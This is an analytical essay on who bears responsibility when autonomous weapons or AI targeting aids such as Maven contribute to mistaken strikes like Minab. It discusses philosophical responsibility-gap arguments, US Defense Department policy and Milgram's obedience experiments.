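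Their argument rests on history and reasoning, and they did not measure how operators behave. It also only partly fits decision-support systems. Deference and routine could affect an analyst who checks a list of proposed targets just as much, but dehumanization is a poor explanation for a mistake like the one in Minab, where the planners reportedly thought they were hitting a naval facility and did not know children were there.

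### A mathematical result about shared decisions

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) use a proof to answer whether a better-designed approval chain could avoid spreading responsibility. They adopt a strict version of the familiar principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In their version, a person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. Responsibility is diffused when two or more people meet this condition for the same outcome.

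Suppose an analyst can drop or forward a proposed target, and a commander who receives it can cancel or approve the strike. To see who is responsible, we work backwards from each outcome and ask who could have guaranteed a different one.

| What happens | Outcome | Could the analyst have guaranteed otherwise? | Could the commander? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst drops the target | No strike | No, the commander might have cancelled it anyway | No, it never arrived |
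| Analyst forwards, commander cancels | No strike | No | Yes, by approving |
| Analyst forwards, commander approves | Strike | Yes, by dropping it | Yes, by cancelling |

When two people can each veto a strike, both are responsible if it kills civilians, because either could have stopped it. Each additional veto adds a safeguard and another responsible person.

Naumov and Tao prove that when two people decide, the only way to rule out diffusion is to make one of them a "dictator", who can bring about any of the possible outcomes whatever the other does. In the example, if the analyst lost the veto and could only advise, the commander would be solely responsible. But diffusion can still occur when there is a dictator. Under the US Constitution, Congress can pass a law on its own by overriding a veto. If the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible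 for the bill's failure because either could have made it law.

With three or more people, a process without diffusion of responsibility must be an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, one person eventually chooses alone among all the outcomes. Who that person is can depend on what happens earlier. For example, an analyst might choose which of two commanders receives the file, and that commander would then decide alone. In simplified form, the proof is that if someone early in the process can rule out a strike, and someone later can too, both are responsible when it goes ahead. To avoid this shared responsibility, everyone before the final decision-maker must leave every outcome open.

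These results cover decisions that people make in turn, knowing all the earlier steps. They don't apply to a secret majority vote, which has no diffusion and no dictator. But with three or more voters, none could have guaranteed a different result alone, so by the same definition nobody is responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) shows that a gap can also appear when people act in turn. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board and then the governor support it. If the board refuses, neither could have guaranteed clemency alone, so under the model neither is responsible for the execution, even if the prisoner was innocent.

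The strict definition produces this strange verdict on a board that said no. Under the same definition, someone who wanted the harm can also escape blame. For example, a commander might gladly approve a strike that a general would have reinstated if the commander had cancelled it. The commander could not have guaranteed that the strike would not happen, and the general never had to act, so neither is to blame under the model. Naumov and Tao cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for the principle, but he discussed it in 1969 in order to reject it, using cases much like this one.

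The model also leaves out ignorance. Everyone in it knows what happened before their turn, and no one can be mistaken about the target. A commander who has a veto but was given a false file counts as responsible, while an analyst who knows the truth but has no veto does not. In practice we would often say the opposite. The model leaves out unequal power too, since a veto counts in full even if using it would end a junior officer's career. Responsibility is also all or nothing, so an official who skipped a check that would probably, but not certainly, have caught the error bears none.

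### Is shared blame smaller blame?

In Naumov and Tao's model, "diffusion" means that at least two people are each responsible for the whole outcome, not that responsibility has thinned out. Jiang and Naumov describe two factories on a river whose fish will die only if both pollute it. Both do, though either could have saved the fish by not polluting, so neither owner can fairly blame the other for half the harm. Similarly, if an analyst and a commander each had good reason to doubt a target but let it through, both may be fully to blame for the deaths.

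The main objection to the idea that approval dissolves responsibility is that another person's signature does not cancel the responsibility of those who have already signed. I think this objection succeeds against the strongest version of the idea. Jiang and Naumov consider it in the form that more people to blame means more accountability. They reply that spreading responsibility often leads to a "circle of blame", in which everyone points to someone else, and to the bystander effect, in which everyone leaves it to others to step in. Their reply describes how people behave, but it does not show that any of them deserves less blame.

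My Lai gives the reply some support as a claim about behaviour. In 1971 Gallup asked 522 Americans about Calley's conviction. According to Digital History, 15% disapproved because they thought what happened was not a crime, while 56% disapproved because they thought many others shared the responsibility. Seventy per cent thought Calley was a scapegoat for people above him. Many respondents therefore treated the guilt of others as a reason to object to punishing the one man a court had convicted.

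The Army's record after My Lai is weaker evidence that blame was impossible to assign, because Peers assigned much of it by name within months. He could not separate the roles of two headquarters in the cover-up, largely because witnesses lied or refused to testify and Barker had died, according to another part of his report at Famous Trials. Better witnesses might have solved that problem. The Army then dropped most of the cases.

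The objection is weaker when everyone's fault is small, as in the bakery case, because it would be unfair to treat each official as if they had knowingly approved an attack on a bakery. The more serious fault may belong to whoever designed a chain that could fail after a few ordinary lapses. Naumov and Tao's model cannot represent that fault because designing the chain is not one of its moves.

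## The view that the machine leaves nobody to blame

Scattered blame is only part of the problem, and a shorter approval chain would solve much of that part. Miller (2025), a philosopher who writes about police and military killing, describes a drone strike carried out by only two people, Analyst and Operator. Analyst studies the video and concludes that a man is burying a roadside bomb. Operator trusts that conclusion and fires. If the man was really mending a water pipe, an investigator would have two people to question and could probably work out whether Analyst had been careless.

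Suppose that software does Analyst's job and makes a mistake that nobody could have foreseen or noticed. The only people involved are Operator and the engineer who built the software, and each seems to have a good excuse. Unlike in the argument about bureaucracy, the gap in responsibility comes from what these people could know and control, so it would remain even in an organisation of two people.

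### Matthias on learning machines

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He started from knowledge and control, the usual conditions for blame. With an ordinary machine, the maker hands control to the user by explaining what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is normally responsible for the fire. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

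A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour can change after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross and uses those records to choose a route. One day it drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it gathered on Mars, which was not part of the original program.

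In his account, programmers lose control gradually. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct a mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so engineers can test its behavior but cannot read what it has learned like a list of facts. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. If the system also keeps learning while in use, even thorough tests may soon be out of date.

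Matthias concluded that blaming the maker or the operator for such errors would be unjust. He thought it unrealistic to give up these machines, and wanted morality and law to find a way to deal with the gap. But he allowed that a manufacturer who failed to warn buyers of the dangers might be responsible for selling the machine.

### Sparrow's elimination argument

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war and reaches a more drastic conclusion. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft understood the situation and acted for a reason, not because of a malfunction. The reason might have been that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be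 charged when the aircraft made the decision.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the armed forces that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deployed it took on that risk. A machine that learns and makes its own choices can also do things its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

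Armed forces usually prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders long-range fire accepts that some shells will miss, and answers for the resulting deaths. Sparrow thinks this comparison weakens as weapons become more autonomous, because a stray shell has not chosen its target. If a weapon really does choose, the officer's orders influence that choice but don't determine it, so punishing the officer means punishing someone for a decision they did not control.

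Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be blamed either, because it cannot be punished. Punishment, in his view, has to make the offender suffer in a way that could prompt sympathy or remorse in others if the offender turned out to be innocent. Switching off a drone does not make it suffer. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would matter as much as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are not mature enough to bear the blame themselves.

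Sparrow's case for a rule against using such weapons also depends on the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe this even to enemies, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that some deaths in any war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, because their users must be unfair either to the victims or to an officer who takes the punishment.

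The example depends heavily on the idea that the machine chooses. Sparrow concedes that the sense in which it "could" have attacked something else "must remain somewhat mysterious". A weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers because it fails to recognise a white flag is much closer to a stray shell than to a murderous pilot, and existing systems make this kind of error. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the journal that published Sparrow's article, goes further and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. Sparrow later granted part of the ethical case for letting machines select targets, in *Robots and respect* (2016).

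### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch warned of an "accountability gap" in a November 2012 press release carried by Common Dreams (2012). Its *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, set out the legal argument in detail. It argued that no court could try the weapon, and that the person who deployed it would be directly guilty only if they meant to commit a crime. Under command responsibility, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. That doctrine would not apply, because a machine cannot form criminal intent and so commits no crime for the commander to answer for. Even if a court overlooked that, the commander might have had no warning or no time to intervene.

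A court can convict a human soldier of a war crime even if no commander could have expected it. Human Rights Watch argued that with an autonomous weapon, nobody would be criminally liable until the first crimes had alerted commanders to the risk. Lawsuits would not solve this, because US law largely protects the military and its contractors from claims over combat. A fund that paid victims regardless of fault would help them financially, but nobody would be condemned or deterred. Human Rights Watch therefore called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of these weapons.

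Some of these obstacles have little to do with autonomy. In one of the report's own examples, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and the passengers' heirs could not sue the United States, even though a human crew had decided to fire. A commander who fires an ordinary missile at the wrong building by mistake also lacks criminal intent. Human Rights Watch concedes that it would be relatively easy to hold the state that used an autonomous weapon responsible. The gap it describes is therefore mainly in punishing individuals, and a ban on autonomous weapons would leave much of that gap open for other weapons.

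The campaign has since changed its demands slightly. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. At least 129 countries supported negotiating a treaty to prohibit and regulate such weapons. Governments have discussed the subject at the United Nations since 2014, but twelve years of talks had produced no binding rules, according to a 2026 commentary, Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*

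### Is deploying an unpredictable weapon already blameworthy?

The simplest reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that somebody decided to use the machine. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, argues that politicians and commanders who know, or should know, that a weapon is unpredictable are morally responsible if they deploy it and it kills unjustly. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. He concludes that there is no moral gap, "even if there is a legal responsibility gap". (In his journal article six months later, he says only that there is "arguably" no moral gap.)

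Matthias had anticipated part of this. He wrote that a statistic about how often a machine works well doesn't rule out errors, and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. For weapons, this conclusion seems hasty. Suppose tests show that a type of drone mistakes a tractor for a tank on one flight in 500, and a commander sends 500 of these drones over farmland. Nobody can predict which drone will attack a farmer, but if the flights are independent, the chance that at least one will make the mistake is 1 − (499/500)^500, or about 63%. The commander knows enough about this risk to be responsible for sending the drones.

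Whether the commander deserves blame then depends on whether the risk was worth taking. Miller would consider how close civilians were, how much damage the weapon could do, and whether it could keep learning during the mission. If the tests were good, the area seemed empty and the alternatives were more dangerous, a death may be the kind of accident that Sparrow accepts in any war. If nobody had tested the weapon properly, the person who deployed it anyway is at fault. This leaves much less room for a responsibility gap than Sparrow supposed.

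The remaining problem is that the commander's wrong can be less serious than the harm it caused. A commander who took a careless risk has done something less wicked than a pilot who deliberately bombs prisoners, even if the same number of people die. Survivors who see the attack as a massacre may feel that a punishment for carelessness, though fair to the commander, is too light for what happened to them.

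### Sharing responsibility, as with human soldiers

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that Sparrow's view, in which an agent who acts autonomously takes all the responsibility, has never been true of war. Soldiers kill on behalf of a political community, under commanders who decide whom to send and what they will do. His main example is Steven Green, a US soldier in Iraq who, with other soldiers, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl. Green also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The Army had waived his criminal record to enlist him, and before the murders he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis.

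Green was fully to blame. Schieman thinks his superiors were also to blame for leaving him armed and on duty, and that they would have been negligent even if he had never killed anyone. A commander's job includes judging whether those sent to fight can tell soldiers from civilians, and Schieman sees no reason to limit this duty to human beings. The US Navy's Captor mine, introduced in the late 1970s, detected Soviet submarines by their sound and launched a torpedo at them. It could have made mistakes, so the Navy was responsible for laying it only at times and in places where the danger to other ships was acceptable.

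Green is an easy case, though, because there were so many warnings. Sparrow could agree that a commander who ignores warnings is negligent. He is more concerned with a weapon that has given no sign of trouble before it kills unlawfully. Schieman answers that if blaming the commander would be unfair, "so much the worse for fairness", since command has always been a heavy burden. That may be a sensible rule about who should resign or lose a command, but it does not show that the commander deserves moral blame, which is what Matthias and Sparrow dispute.

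The state can take over part of the burden by compensating the victims and explaining what happened. Miller adds that armed forces can redesign roles so that, before anyone uses the weapon, someone already has a duty to answer for it. Neither step makes anyone responsible in the way Green was, as the person who did the killing and deserved punishment for it.

### Errors that began in training

Software can learn to misclassify people years before a commander is involved in a strike, and by the time someone dies, the link to the original human error is obscure. Responsible Statecraft calls this "temporal accountability collapse". Its example is the US drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen, which sometimes targeted people partly because they were men of military age living in a particular town. A system trained on records of those campaigns could learn the same crude rule.

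The database entries in the Minab and bakery cases were also years out of date, so the delay is not new. The more important difference is that an investigator can find the wrong entry in a database, but nobody can find a line in a neural network that classifies a man of a certain age as a fighter.

Even so, people chose the training data and decided which tests to run. If they used data they knew to be unreliable, or never tested the system on civilians, they were at fault, even if the strike came years later. Proving it may be very hard, especially if they kept poor records, but that is a problem of evidence that better records would reduce. Matthias's responsibility gap would appear only if the developers had chosen the data and tested the system carefully, and it had still learned something false that no reasonable test would have revealed.

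### When a human approves each target

In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considered the obvious solution of having an expert approve each diagnosis. But he pointed out that the software was meant for places without an expert, and that nobody would need it where one was available. This objection does not apply to Maven, whose users include trained analysts.

Sparrow thought that requiring human approval would avoid his problem for a while. He expected this to be temporary, because combat would become too fast for people and enemies would attack the communication links that human approval relied on. He also noticed that approval might not be enough. A fighter pilot may have to act on a display where software has already marked each aircraft as friend or foe. If the software is wrong, it is unclear whether we can still blame the pilot. Human Rights Watch excluded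 weapons from its 2015 argument if an operator could effectively review and veto each strike. Ten years later it still distinguished targeting advice from autonomous weapons, but warned that both rely on the same technology.

The argument therefore applies to decision-support systems only where the reviewer cannot do a proper review. A reviewer who has recent pictures and ten minutes to study them, but approves the target without looking, is to blame in the ordinary way. If a superior allows only ten seconds for each target, the reviewer has a much better excuse, but the superior does not, because anyone who sets that pace should know that the approval will be nominal. Nominal approval usually moves blame up the chain of command, and it leaves nobody to blame only if a proper review would also have missed the error.

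Responsible Statecraft objects that officers who approve AI-generated targets verify nothing, because they cannot inspect the reasoning behind them. But an officer can check a new photograph of a building without knowing why the software labelled it a depot. In Minab, a recent image could have revealed the school, and the known error was in the target database, not in Maven. Unless the Pentagon's report reveals a software fault that nobody could have caught, the use of AI does not explain why nobody would be to blame for that strike.

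## The view that commanders remain responsible

Many military officers would say that the chain of command already establishes who is responsible for a mistaken strike. In their view, whoever has authority over a decision is responsible for it, even after delegating the work to a staff, a subordinate or a machine. If nobody is punished, the people with the power to investigate and punish have chosen not to use it.

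### The sleeping captain

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 essay by Filler, illustrates the principle with a US Navy rule. A Defense Department institute published the essay, but it gives only its author's views. Under the rule, a captain loses command if a negligent crew causes a collision, even if the captain was asleep at the time. The Navy doesn't expect captains to stay awake all the time, but it does expect them to build a crew that can sail safely while they sleep.

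This reasoning offers an answer to the problem of many hands. In the bakery case, the commander who approved the target list never saw the date on the photographs, but ran a process that did not require anyone to check it. That was one large failure, even if each lapse lower down was small.

The same principle applies to machines. Rifles and missiles have no intentions, so the intent behind an attack has always been that of the people who ordered it. Filler compares trusting an algorithm without question to opening fire on an unverified report. Commanders who cannot explain when a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate a lethal task to it.

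Filler therefore sides with Miller against Matthias, and holds that the offence is using a machine without understanding it. But Filler accepts that refusing to use AI can also be wrong if using it would have reduced the harm.

The comparison with a captain has limits too. Losing a command is a professional penalty, which the Navy can impose without proving that the captain deserves moral blame, let alone prison. The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower still, since it requires a crime by a subordinate. A ship also has one captain, whereas the command that fired the missiles in the Minab strike relied on another organisation's database.

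### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American attempt to write this principle into policy for autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive does not ban any particular weapons, although people inside and outside the Pentagon often think it does, as a commentary in Lawfare points out. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version to reporters, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover early laboratory research, Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

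The directive requires senior officials to give some weapons an extra review. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classes a weapon as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator chooses the targets, even if the weapon then steers itself towards them. A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds would normally need the senior review, which has two stages.

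| Stage | Who must approve | What they must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows appropriate human judgment and limits the effects of failures; the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions; there is a plan for realistic testing; lawyers have done a preliminary review |
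| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Realistic tests show that the weapon works reliably; the safeguards are in place; trained operators can understand its controls and limits; lawyers have completed their review |

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review unless they also have an autonomous mode. Some defensive weapons that an operator supervises, such as a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, are also exempt if they target objects and not people. The exemption also covers weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, for example by jamming a radar. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review for any other weapon in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

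The directive's best-known phrase requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise this judgment in advance, by deciding where a drone may search, for how long and for what, so the phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never been clearly defined. An investigator would therefore struggle to prove that an official had allowed too little judgment.

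The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons systems also requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, according to an official Pentagon account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The paperwork should therefore show who accepted the weapon's risks and who decided to use it in a particular place. But the directive sets no penalty for officials who approve a weapon that later kills the wrong people.

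### Does it cover software that recommends targets?

Software that only recommends targets does not need the senior review. If it is part of a weapon, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, because the definition allows software to find, identify and prioritise possible targets while an operator makes the choice. If it is a separate program like Maven, officials generally do not treat it as a weapon. Minab therefore falls outside the review if, as the Pentagon says, humans chose the targets.

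CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) criticises this arrangement, arguing that officials still apply the directive to the drone or missile that delivers the explosive, although the software directing it may soon decide to strike. It proposes that the definition include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That change would still leave out a program whose user picks each target. Elsewhere, the same analysis says the directive should cover any military AI agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would probably include Maven. The difference matters a great deal because most known military AI supports human decisions. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for a more modest update, but agrees that people cannot settle on what "autonomous weapons" means.

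### Where the policy stands in 2026

The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the department to require that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, which Liang takes as a sign that earlier restraints could be reconsidered. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

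The memorandum suggests how the update might treat human oversight. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". This is a weaker safeguard than approval beforehand, because an officer who sees that a missile has hit a school can correct only later strikes.

The memorandum also states that commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable". CSIS treats this as part of a general system of accountability for AI. In context, though, the sentence is about free speech, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention targeting.

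In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the military keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It would also create a central register of failures and near misses. Liang was unsure the bill would win final passage, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

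### Heller's comparison with human mistakes

A rule can make someone responsible for every decision without making that person a criminal whenever a decision causes harm. Kevin Jon Heller, the lawyer who argues that people remain responsible for the rules they give a weapon, used this point against the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2023 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. A soldier who honestly mistakes a vehicle full of civilians for an enemy tank and attacks it is not a war criminal, and neither is a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Wars between humans already cause many deaths for which no court can convict anyone, so Heller thinks autonomous weapons raise a special problem only if they cause more such deaths. He expects them to cause fewer, because he thinks they will identify targets more accurately.

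It is fair to compare a machine's error rate with that of soldiers, but the number of mistakes also depends on the number of attacks. Suppose soldiers misidentify 10 of every 1,000 vehicles they attack, and a machine misidentifies only 4. If soldiers would attack 1,000 vehicles in a given period and the machine allows 10,000 attacks, mistakes rise from 10 to 40. This is a realistic concern, because Maven reportedly allowed a tenfold increase in targets on the first day of the Iran war.

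Bo replied to Heller in the same journal in 2025 with *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. Bo doubts that human and machine errors can be compared at all. Armed forces have not published reliable figures on human targeting errors, and a machine's accuracy in tests may not carry over to a new battlefield. Soldiers and software also increasingly work together. Suppose someone labels training data badly, the software produces a wrong label as a result, and an analyst accepts it because it came from the software. It makes little sense to count that mistake as either human or mechanical.

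Bo agrees that many mistakes in war already go unpunished, but denies that this is inevitable. The law mostly punishes intended harm, governments lack the will to pursue other cases, and officials assume that some mistakes are bound to happen. People could change all three. Bo quotes two American scholars, Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, on how everyone who takes part in a strike can feel blameless. The person who estimates casualties feels that the commander pushed for an unrealistic figure, while the commander trusts the information and sees a figure within the permitted limit. Both can then blame faulty intelligence.

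That can happen without AI, which supports Heller's claim that the gap is old. Bo fears that AI will make such cases more common by adding people and steps, and that courts will then blame the nearest operator. This was a prediction, since nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving AI targeting.

### Blaming the targeting process

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), law professor Rebecca Crootof applies a similar argument to Minab. She compares the strike with two in Afghanistan, one on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and a drone strike in Kabul in 2021. In both Afghan cases, she argues, the people involved read ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed. AI can spread such errors faster, but in her view the underlying fault is a poor process for choosing and checking targets.

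The Pentagon had started to fix that process. In August 2022 it published a plan for reducing civilian harm, and it then hired about 166 people to carry it out. It did this partly to make the military more effective. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, and that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. According to Crootof, the Pentagon scrapped the policies and eliminated the jobs under Hegseth.

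Crootof wrote in April, before most of the reporting on how the school stayed on the target list. Much of what came out later fits Crootof's diagnosis, including the unlinked databases, the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed and the lack of a civilian-harm review of the site. But it does not prove that the abolished staff would have noticed the school. The Kunduz and Kabul strikes cannot show whether such staff would have prevented the harm either, because both happened before the 2022 plan existed. Pentagon investigators also reportedly named overreliance on AI as one cause among several, so the software may be partly relevant.

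Filler argues more broadly that any accountability gap created by AI results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Institutions decide how much testing a system gets, how long reviewers have and whether anyone keeps records. Filler warns that AI can work as a "moral car wash", in which a strike passes through confidence scores and validation checks until leaders feel that it was authorised by a procedure and not by them. He would allow the military to use a system only when it can show in advance which people answer for that system.

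"Any" is too strong, because institutional choices do not so easily explain an error that would have survived good tests and a careful review. Blaming an institution also doesn't settle which people in it should be held responsible. Crootof points to the leaders who removed the safeguards. Under the captain rule, it would be the commander who approved the strikes, who may have had fewer staff to check them than a predecessor would have had.

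### A rule is not a penalty

A rule that someone is responsible does not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible. In the Minab case, there is still no public sign that anyone has lost their post. The existing rules on AI may also have limited force. According to a Government Accountability Office report, officials acknowledge that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always follow its guidelines closely (covered in Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

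A commander's superiors are best placed to punish the commander, but if responsibility rises with authority, they may share the blame, which would give them a reason not to punish anyone. A general who concludes that a subordinate ran a careless targeting process invites questions about who allowed it, who cut the staff and who set the pace. The Navy has less of this problem after a collision, because an admiral can usually remove a captain without admitting fault.

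Defenders of the view can reply that a commander can be responsible without being punished, just as a thief nobody catches is still a thief. This is a good answer if the claim is only about who deserves blame, but it may make the view impossible to test. If supporters treat a court-martial as proof that the commander was responsible, and the lack of one as proof only that the institution failed, then no outcome could count against the view. Supporters need separate evidence that a particular person could have prevented the harm and should have done so.

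In Minab, evidence for this view would be a record showing that a named commander saw a relevant warning, or had the time and means to order a check and did not. The view would be weaker if investigators found that the system was well tested, the data were current and reviewers had enough time, and still could not identify anything that anyone should have done differently. Matthias and Sparrow would need that kind of finding to support their argument, and a series of cases that investigators traced to skipped checks would count against it.

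Heller and Bo would need figures for mistakes and attacks, with and without AI, and a record of what happened to the people involved. Crootof's diagnosis would gain support if misidentifications fell after a force restored its checks but kept the same software. Someone who doubts that the rules are ever enforced would want to see officers removed or tried after mistaken strikes, including officers senior enough to have set the pace of attacks, and would not be persuaded by another signed directive.

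## Whether people in a chain of command feel less responsible

Psychologists can test whether orders and shared tasks make people feel less responsible and do more harm, though they can't settle who deserves blame for a mistaken strike. Their experiments compare volunteers who act on orders, or only pass them on, with volunteers who choose for themselves.

### Milgram's experiments

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men from around New Haven, Connecticut, for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but was working for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter then strapped the learner into a chair in the next room.

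Each time the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next switch on a machine marked from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The learner received no shocks, but the teacher had been given a real 45-volt sample and had good reason to think the machine worked. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave one of four set replies, ranging from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

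Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 men (65%) continued to 450. Milgram later recalled in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists had expected about one person in a thousand to reach 450 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled or dug their nails into their skin, and one had such a violent fit of nervous laughter that Milgram stopped the session.

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against the original data sheets and pooled 21 of the versions. The table gives the results most relevant to an approval chain.

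| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner cries out from the next room (the usual baseline) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves, with only a phone number for contact | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
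| Teacher reads out the words while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

In Milgram's experiments, almost all participants who only assisted the person giving the shocks stayed to the end. One possible reason is that helping feels less like harming. Another is that refusing may have seemed pointless, because the person giving the shocks could have carried on alone. A planner who matches a weapon to a building is in a similar position, since a colleague could finish the job. But an official who must sign off on the strike could stop it by refusing.

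In 1974 the psychologists Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann ran an Australian version of Milgram's obedience experiment that more closely resembled an approval chain. One person received the order and passed it on, and another carried it out. The people who passed on orders obeyed more often than the people who carried them out. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) also describes this pattern.

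Teachers were also less likely to continue when the learner showed distress. In a pilot study where the learner showed none, almost every teacher went to 450 volts, according to Scientific American. Most staff who approve a strike hear nothing from the people near the target either.

### Two explanations of obedience

Milgram thought that people who accept someone's authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out that person's wishes. They still care about doing the job properly, but Milgram wrote that such a person "feels no responsibility for the content of the actions that the authority prescribes" (quoted in Blass, 1999, *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*). Kelman and Hamilton's idea of authorization is similar.

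The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think Milgram's volunteers were more willing than that. (Nick Haslam, who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*, is a different person.) Their theory, called engaged followership, is that people harm others because they identify with a cause and with whoever leads it. Milgram's volunteers, who played the role of teacher, believed they were helping science. Reicher, Haslam and a colleague asked psychologists and students to rate how strongly 15 versions of Milgram's experiment would lead a teacher to identify with the experimenter or the learner. Obedience was higher in versions where the raters expected teachers to identify with the experimenter.

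In a later study that the two men ran with Megan Birney, appeals to the needs of science kept people going better than direct orders did (University of Queensland, 2014). Other researchers varied which science participants thought they were serving, and PsyPost reported that those who believed they were advancing neuroscience were more likely to finish the task than those who believed they were advancing social science. The difference was clear among postgraduates but slight in the general public, so the effect of a cause may depend on how much people already care about it.

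Milgram's theory predicts that an officer on a targeting staff who privately doubts the war will approve as many questionable files as an enthusiast, provided a superior is asking for them, and that both will become more careful when the superior leaves the room. Haslam and Reicher's theory predicts that the enthusiast will approve more files whether or not anyone is watching, and may be proud of the pace. If they are right, an order to slow down would do little good unless the staff also came to see checking as part of winning the war.

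Milgram's results don't show which of these explanations is right. Obedience fell sharply when the experimenter left, which fits the theory that people enter an agentic state and stop feeling responsible for what they do. But that theory makes it hard to explain why participants sweated and trembled. In the pooled data, factors involving the experimenter and factors involving the learner had similar effects on obedience. Haslam and colleagues concluded that any explanation that leaves out either set of factors is incomplete.

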